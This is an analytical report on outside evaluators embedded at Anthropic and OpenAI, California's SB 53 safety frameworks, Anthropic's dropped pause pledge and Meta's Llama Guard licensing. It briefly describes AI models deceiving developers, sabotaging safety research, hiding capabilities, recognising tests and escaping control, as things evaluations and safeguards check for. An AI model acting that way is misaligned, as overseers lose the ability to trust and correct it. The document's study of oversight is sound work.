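On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to admitting *embedded evaluators*. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, where he is chief executive, would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

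Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators, unlike ordinary testers, could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, talk to staff, and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

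The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that on 22 September OpenAI named four areas it wanted assessed and seven principles, one of which was that the company should have time to fix faults before an evaluator published them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because a publicly known fault is easier to exploit, but the delay also gives the company some influence over when bad news appears.

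Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Careful drafting can't easily resolve this conflict, since the details of how a company trains a model may be both valuable intellectual property and the main evidence that the model is dangerous. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations.

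Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

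The two news reports differ on what METR can see. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News describes the same three categories as material that Anthropic can have removed from METR's publications. Under the UA.News account, METR could still take this material into account in its conclusions. If Reuters is right, METR has to judge the risk of Anthropic's models without knowing exactly how they are built.

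These terms apply only to METR, the sole evaluator in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge.

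Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. It has compared its METR arrangement to stationing government examiners in the largest banks, but a bank cannot pick its examiners or stop admitting them.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own agreements with four groups on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is to find out whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Transluce is to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment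 tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is the least like an independent evaluation. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

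| Agreement | Systems seen | Duration | Who may publish | Who may redact | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | From October 2026 | METR, without approval | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Four months | Apollo, in two reports | OpenAI, for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
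| OpenAI with Goodfire | Internals of models during training runs | Unspecified | Goodfire, as the work progresses | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| OpenAI with METR | Checkpoints, recorded task attempts and monitoring records from one training run | First phase covers that run | Unspecified | Unspecified | Other training runs |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Transluce, for models that OpenAI has released | Unspecified | Publication of results on internal-only models |

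Most of the OpenAI terms in the table come from the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes. The contract may contain terms that the table marks "unspecified", since OpenAI's protocols contain a section on publication and disclosure periods.

The Apollo agreement is the most detailed. Apollo can study relevant code and datasets, question models at intermediate stages of training, and read reinforcement learning results along with the rewards and available records of the model's reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that OpenAI may withhold information if supplying it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable.

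Information from conversations is harder for Apollo to use. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some evidence was missing, but they might not be able to tell whether it mattered.

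Access to staff is also limited. OpenAI selects the employees that Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

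Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of its criticism. According to a footnote, METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed in October. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz regards as the primary job of an embedded evaluator.

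The pilots compare well with OpenAI's earlier practice. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six, for a combined 18 working days. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days between them.

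### Apollo's complaint and the dismissals

Apollo had called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. By early December, it said that OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce also said that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

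OpenAI said the pilot gave Apollo models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. This is compatible with Meinke's account, because OpenAI could have supplied all of this for only part of one training run. Records from part of one model's training cannot settle one of the four claims Apollo set out to test, which is that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.

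When researchers criticised the programme in November, OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, but Altman had set one in September.

By then OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Public evidence does not show which account is right. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why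 these talks were happening at all after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

All three saw the November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They are former employees in a dispute with OpenAI, so they have reason to judge it harshly, but they also know how it handles outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, its remaining staff may now be more guarded with evaluators. That would make the access less valuable even if no contract changed.

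OpenAI never provided the employee-like access it promised, so it has not withdrawn a service here in the sense used so far. Its evaluators see more and stay longer than they did in the tests of o3 and GPT-5, but they have much less access than OpenAI pledged in September or than METR has at Anthropic.

### What the law requires

The European Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this kind of work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it, so they must use outside evaluators unless an exemption applies. But a signatory can meet this obligation by having qualified outsiders test a model before release, without letting them work inside the company.

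No American statute required either company to admit an outside evaluator in 2026. California and New York laws leave outside testing optional, and the audits that Illinois requires do not begin until 2028. The federal government has asked developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, according to Semafor, but it did not plan to publish the framework's details.

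Several legislatures have considered using government-licensed private auditors to oversee AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five such organisations. Certification by one of them would strengthen a company's position in court but would not give it immunity.

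California's SB 813 would have gone further and shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the bill failed in the 2026 session, although at least one other report says it became law. This disagreement matters little here because the scheme was optional, so developers would have had no duty to use an auditor.

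LawAI's main objection to these schemes is that the developer would typically select and pay its auditor, which would give the auditor a financial reason not to be too strict. The voluntary agreements share this feature. LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a risk. Requiring audits by law would make them harder to cancel, but it would not by itself make them more independent than METR's work at Anthropic.

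### Why the companies opened up

Legal duties may have encouraged some of the growth, since outside testing counts towards compliance with the Code. METR's reviews for Anthropic multiplied while the Code and SB 53 were coming into effect. But a conventional test before release would count just as much, so the duties do not explain why Anthropic gave six outsiders laptops and office space. Both companies also cited the voluntary White House Accord when they announced their programmes.

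The companies' wish to avoid stricter rules better explains the form the programmes took. According to Reuters, AI companies present external evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. OpenAI's lobbying fits this explanation only in part. CSO Online (2026) reports that in June, a day after a White House executive order on AI, OpenAI proposed compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release. A company trying to prevent all regulation would be unlikely to propose this. But OpenAI also argued that regulators should have no power to decide whether a model could be released, and a company that wanted to avoid licensing might well offer evaluation instead.

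The July incidents best explain the timing. Outside evaluators had been asking for deeper access for years, and the chief executives promised it within two months of the Hugging Face break-in, after the details had shaken the industry and alarmed the public. But they cannot be the whole cause, because METR's work at Anthropic was already expanding in March. The incidents also made strict legislation more likely, so fear of new accidents and fear of new laws both pushed the companies to grant deeper access.

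California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI was negotiating with evaluators well before that, so the suit did not cause the agreements. The prospect of litigation could have made the company more cautious about what evaluators might see and write, which is how liability could lead a developer to withdraw voluntary safety services. But the only motive on record for OpenAI's caution about publication is to protect trade secrets.

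The incidents probably prompted the September pledges, and political pressure made outside evaluation attractive to promise. Existing duties played a smaller part, and there is no sign that they crowded out evaluation at either company. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the same White House accord, so their conduct can serve as a partial check. If they also give outsiders employee-like access without having had a comparable incident, political pressure becomes a more likely explanation.

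A harder test will come in Illinois in 2028. A developer that must pay for a statutory audit could decide that it no longer needs METR working inside the company, even if the auditor sees less than METR does.

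## Published safety frameworks after California made them binding

California's SB 53 left outside testing optional, but since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which had been voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for regulators and kept an older policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI's new document is vaguer than its old policy on several important points. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy to remove its best-known promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Fear of liability may have shaped OpenAI's document, but competition explains Anthropic's change better than liability does.

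### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a working group to design another approach, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), the enacted text, places the heaviest duties on companies that exceed both its computing and revenue thresholds. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the computing total, so a company can cross that threshold by improving an existing model. Companies that exceed only the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

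The law concerns only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

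A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Some concern the models: how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company. Others concern the company's conduct, including how it secures unreleased models, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors and makes sure staff follow the framework. But the company sets its own danger thresholds and chooses the safeguards.

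Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report includes basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card, the technical document that developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

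Developers may change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Failing to follow their own framework also counts as a violation. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

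### Why a vague promise is safer

Before 2026, a developer that broke a published promise risked embarrassment. Now it may also have to pay a fine, but only if someone can show that it broke the promise. Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of a commitment on outside testing (both invented):

- *Measurable:* "Before we release a model, two outside teams will test the final version for at least 20 working days, and we will fix every severe fault they find."
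- *Discretionary:* "We may seek input from outside experts where appropriate, and we will consider it before release."

If one team gets only 15 days, the company has broken the first promise, and the attorney general could prove it with little more than the dates. The company could keep the second promise without giving outsiders any access. The law requires only a description of the company's approach to outside assessment, so either promise would probably satisfy it, and a cautious lawyer would choose the second.

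The fine is a small part of this incentive. If the company had a one in ten chance of missing the 20 days, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. For a company that earns $500 million, even the full $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. But SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so several releases under one broken promise might bring several fines. A lawsuit could also expose internal documents, which most companies would fear more than the fine.

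The law limits this incentive. A company can't abandon its framework the way some online platforms left a European disinformation code before it gained legal weight. The framework must also address all ten subjects, but this requirement does little to make the company's promises firm.

A company also has less need to be vague if it can change a specific promise openly. A developer that expects to fall short of its promised 20 days can reduce the promise to ten and publish its reasons. The wording of SB 53 seems to give it up to 30 days to publish the change, so it could release the model first. The main deterrent is then the embarrassment of explaining why ten days are enough.

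Embarrassment has so far had limited effect on whether developers keep their safety commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded leading developers on how well they kept the ones they made in Seoul. CSIS reports that Anthropic received a B− and the others a C or worse. A reputation for safety matters more to a company that sells itself on safety, as Anthropic does, than to one that competes mainly on price or performance.

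A company can also keep two documents, a modest one for the regulator and an ambitious one that remains voluntary. It can then continue to make specific promises without risking a fine each time it breaks one. This preserves the voluntary service, but the promises that constrain the company most are no longer legally enforceable.

The separation may also be less complete than companies hope. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policies of Anthropic and OpenAI arguably fit that definition too. The law also bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, in any document. A company could therefore break the law by falsely saying it was following its voluntary policy.

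### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*, its safety framework since 2023. OpenAI described this classification as a precaution in the model's system card.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The watchdog said OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that its framework required at this level. Such safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

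OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it did not look ambiguous to him.

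The disputed passage in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The risk column includes long-range autonomy. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is therefore more natural, although OpenAI can argue that the safeguards are meant to address the risk listed beside them. The clause also applies to use inside OpenAI, not public release, so a court deciding whether OpenAI broke its promise would need to know how widely its staff had been using the model.

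OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out this ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The doubt is greater because some models recognise tests, a problem that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) also raises. A promise that depends on an ability nobody can measure well leaves the company a lot of discretion, even if the promise is firmly worded.

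The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint did not establish that OpenAI broke the law. The law's good-faith exception might not have helped OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework.

Still, the dispute shows that developers have an incentive to be vague. OpenAI wrote the clause in April 2025, before anyone could fine the company for breaking it, and within weeks of the law taking effect the clause was the basis of a public accusation. A company that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" would have been much harder to accuse. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because developers can adopt whatever plan they like as long as they follow it and are honest about it.

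### OpenAI's separate legal document

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the complaint, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as its framework under SB 53. The document also publicly summarizes the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the European Code of Practice. The *Preparedness Framework* remains in use, and OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

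| Subject | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Highest level of cyber capability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No rule to halt development; no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
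| Misalignment safeguards at the second-highest cyber level | Required for large-scale internal use | No specific requirement |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it judges that a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Manipulation of people | Dealt with outside the framework | Included, but the approach is exploratory |

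The rows on cyber capability and outside testing are what one would expect from the incentive problem. The document that exposes OpenAI to fines has no equivalent of the clause in the Midas Project's complaint, and it uses "may" where the voluntary document uses a conditional "will". The two documents define the danger at the highest cyber level in nearly the same words, but only the voluntary one calls for OpenAI to stop development.

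OpenAI has not linked these choices to liability, and there is a more innocent explanation. A public summary is naturally less specific than the full document, and the full European version may contain firmer commitments. The older framework also still contains its stricter clauses, so the two documents together include every promise OpenAI made in 2025, although the company may now argue that only the weaker set is enforceable in California.

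In other respects, the law led OpenAI to disclose more. The legal document covers much smaller disasters than the voluntary one. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had moved out of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Manipulation was included because of the European rules, since the American state laws do not cover it. OpenAI says it prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring models after release, and it has set no danger levels for it. The rules on minimum contents therefore made OpenAI discuss more subjects without making it promise much about them.

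OpenAI's framework already left the company wide discretion before California's law. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined whether the April 2025 version allows, encourages, requests or demands particular actions by OpenAI's leaders. They compared it with 24 categories of risk from an MIT repository and found that it requests evaluation of a small minority of them and demands evaluation of none. The framework also lets the chief executive reject the advice of the company's safety group.

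This result follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues treat the framework as a document that cannot bind the company that wrote it, and by that standard hardly any voluntary policy could demand an evaluation. A law that fines a company for ignoring its framework can turn some of those requests into demands. But even under SB 53, OpenAI would be following its framework if its chief executive overruled the safety group.

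The April 2025 revision had itself loosened earlier promises. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, the company would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. In that last case, the framework requires OpenAI to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

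Newsom did not sign SB 53 until five months later. OpenAI may have expected a law like it, but an exception that depends on what rivals release is much more clearly a response to competition.

OpenAI does not seem to have found SB 53 very burdensome. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 had not required the break-in to be reported, because it counts losing control of a model as an incident only if this causes death or bodily injury. A company that mainly feared liability would probably not ask for more of it, unless it expected the new rules to bind its rivals too. By then OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules because of the break-in, so the break-in, and not only SB 53, could explain any later changes to its frameworks.

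### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* on 19 December 2025, before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers weapons, hacking, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and it describes how Anthropic sorts models into capability tiers.

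When Anthropic announced its framework under California's SB 53, it said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, arguing that the law would ensure that developers' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a commitment to pause development. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures that each level required. Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put those measures in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

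The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone may let less careful companies take the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reflects this concern in its structure, with a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent.

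Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. They had good reason to be angry, because the pledge was supposed to bind Anthropic when pausing would hurt the company, and a fast-moving rival is the most likely reason it would. A promise to pause only when the company has a comfortable lead protects the public much less.

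The new policy added a requirement for regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models and set out when outsiders will review them. According to Anthropic's record of changes, version 3.2 in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Earlier that month, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its safety goals, and it replaced one of them with more detailed goals. These measures make it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing, but unlike the old pledge, none of them commits Anthropic to stop training a model.

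SB 53 probably did not cause the change. In December, Anthropic had already removed most of its risk of being fined for breaking the pledge by designating a different document as its legal framework. Deleting the pledge in February added little legal protection and obviously hurt its reputation. Competition would have given Anthropic the same reason to delete the pledge even without the law.

SB 53 could still have contributed by weakening the motive to pre-empt regulation. This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic well, because it had supported the California law and was asking for a federal one.

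SB 53 would not have preserved the pledge even if Anthropic had included it in the compliance framework. The company could still have removed it, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published both immediately anyway. The law lets a developer abandon a promise but, as Anthropic had said in December, can prevent it from doing so quietly.

### Transparency was falling before the law applied

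The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives a broader view of how much developers disclose. Each company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model's properties, and what happens after its release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score for 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computing power, and about how people used their models.

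The drop probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers introduced new indicators in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because the test was harder and the group of companies was different, the average could have fallen even if no company had become more secretive.

Whatever its true size, the fall came before SB 53's duties began in January 2026, which counts against the law as its cause. Companies might have cut back in anticipation after Newsom signed the law in September 2025, but SB 53 does not require them to disclose training data or computing power, so saying less about these would not have reduced their exposure under the law. Midjourney, an image-generation company, also scored as badly as xAI, although CSIS lists only xAI among the developers with models above California's computing threshold.

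An effect of the European rules is harder to rule out. Their duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, a few months before the index appeared, and require developers to document their models. A company could have stopped publishing some information and given it only to regulators and business customers. Separate scores for the companies that each law covers, on the same indicators before and after its duties began, would be better evidence than the average.

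## Free safety tools: Llama Guard in Europe and the closure of Perspective API

Since September 2024, Meta has barred companies based in the European Union from running the image-reading versions of Llama Guard, its free filter for AI models. European data protection law is the most likely cause, though Meta has since released another image-reading model without that restriction. Google is closing Perspective API, a free filter for abusive comments, to everyone at the end of 2026, but there is no evidence that any law led it to do so.

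### What a safety classifier does

A *safety classifier* is a model that reads a message and labels it as acceptable or harmful. In an example on Meta's download page, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, a developer gives the classifier the question "how do I make a bomb?" and gets back the word "unsafe" and the code S9, which stands for indiscriminate weapons. S9 is one of 14 categories, which include hate, self-harm, privacy and false information about elections. Llama Guard 4 also reads images and runs on a single graphics processor, so a small company could run it.

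A developer can check what users ask, what the chatbot answers, or both. Checking questions stops a harmful request before it reaches the chatbot, while checking only answers lets the chatbot try to handle the request well. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking questions prevented more violations but also led to more refusals.

The filter makes many mistakes. On Meta's own test of English replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if a chatbot gave 1,000 replies and 100 were harmful, the filter would catch 69 of the harmful replies and flag 99 harmless ones. With single images, it caught only 41% of harmful replies. A company that relies on Llama Guard alone is therefore only partly protected, but better protected than it would be with no filter.

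### Who may use Llama Guard in Europe

Meta licenses its Llama models worldwide, but its use policy withdraws some of the rights granted. For "any multimodal models" in the Llama 3.2 family, meaning models that handle images as well as text, Meta grants no rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. This exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product containing such a model.

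The exclusion clearly covers the first image-reading version of the filter. Meta prints the whole policy on the download page for *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, and its description of the model on Microsoft's Azure platform repeats the exclusion in the getting-started instructions.

The EU exclusion almost certainly applies to Llama Guard 4 too, although Meta's description of it doesn't mention the EU. Its licence incorporates the Llama 4 use policy, which contains the same clause, as the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB shows, and Meta calls the model "natively multimodal". The clause makes no exception for safety tools.

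Meta explains the limits of the exclusion in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, which deals with multimodal Llama models in general:

| Who wants to use the model | Position under Meta's terms |
|---|---|
| Company with its principal place of business in the EU | Excluded |
| Individual domiciled in the EU | Excluded for personal purposes; allowed when working for a non-EU company |
| Non-EU company with developers in an EU office | Allowed |
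| Non-EU affiliate of an EU company | Allowed, but the EU company may not take part in development or distribution |
| EU customer of a product that contains the model | Allowed as an end user |
| Researcher, university or government agency with a prohibited use | May ask Meta, which decides case by case |

A social network in Berlin may therefore buy a moderation service that an American company has built on Llama Guard 4, but it may not run the same model on its own computers. In practice, access can be more restricted than the licence requires. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quotes a notice on Hugging Face that Meta had disallowed access to a Llama 3.2 multimodal model "in the EU". A block based on location would also stop an American company's staff in Paris from using the model, although the licence allows them to.

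The clause doesn't cover text-only models, so European companies can still use the older text versions of Llama Guard 3. But they can't use the newest filter, Llama Guard 4, even if they need to filter only text, because Meta merged its text and image filters in that version. On Meta's figures, the older text filter caught about 65% of harmful English replies, compared with 69% for Llama Guard 4, but did slightly better than the newer one in seven other languages, including French, German, Italian and Spanish.

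The exclusion mainly hurts companies' ability to filter images. Llama Guard 3 Vision was, to Meta's knowledge, the first safety classifier for chatbots that interpret images. Meta trained it to flag, among other things, replies that identify a real person from a photograph. A dispute about privacy apparently led to European companies losing this tool, which could have helped them protect people's privacy.

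### Data protection law or the AI Act

Meta announced the restriction in July 2024, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop: Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024) reported that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act, which was not yet in force. In May Meta had announced a plan to train models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. Regulators ordered it to pause in June, and about two weeks later privacy authorities across the region sent it dozens of questions.

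Meta planned to launch the model in Britain, where privacy law is nearly identical, and told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer to interpret existing law than regulators elsewhere. If so, the text of the GDPR mattered less than the uncertainty about how regulators would apply it. Meta also said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. Its account deserves some suspicion, because it was in a dispute with the regulators and had an interest in showing that their caution would leave Europeans worse off.

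Meta builds Llama Guard from its Llama models, so any legal doubt about those models' training data carries over to the safety tool. Meta made the first image-reading version by further training a Llama 3.2 model, and made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down a Llama 4 model and retraining it. Llama 4's data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

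The AI Act is a weaker explanation. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the Act's transparency requirements motivated the Llama 4 exclusion, but this looks like a guess. The Act's duties on general-purpose models also apply to text models, which Meta kept offering in Europe. Meta refused to sign the Act's code of practice in July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), but the Llama clause was already ten months old by then. The Act may have given Meta another reason to keep the exclusion, but it was probably not the original reason.

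Privacy law does not fully explain why the exclusion lasted, either. Silicon UK reported in April 2025 that Meta would train on public posts by EU users after all. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that accepts images as input. Anyone may download and modify it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no European exclusion, and NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists it for use worldwide. Both the GDPR and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models still applied when it was released.

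Competition may have changed Meta's calculation. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay with the release attacking American restrictions that he said benefited foreign laboratories. Meta may also have become more confident about its training data. Either way, the law left Meta a choice, and Meta has not changed its terms for Llama Guard. Its FAQ page, which already lists Muse Glimmer, still excludes European companies from the older multimodal models.

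### The AI Act's open-source exemptions

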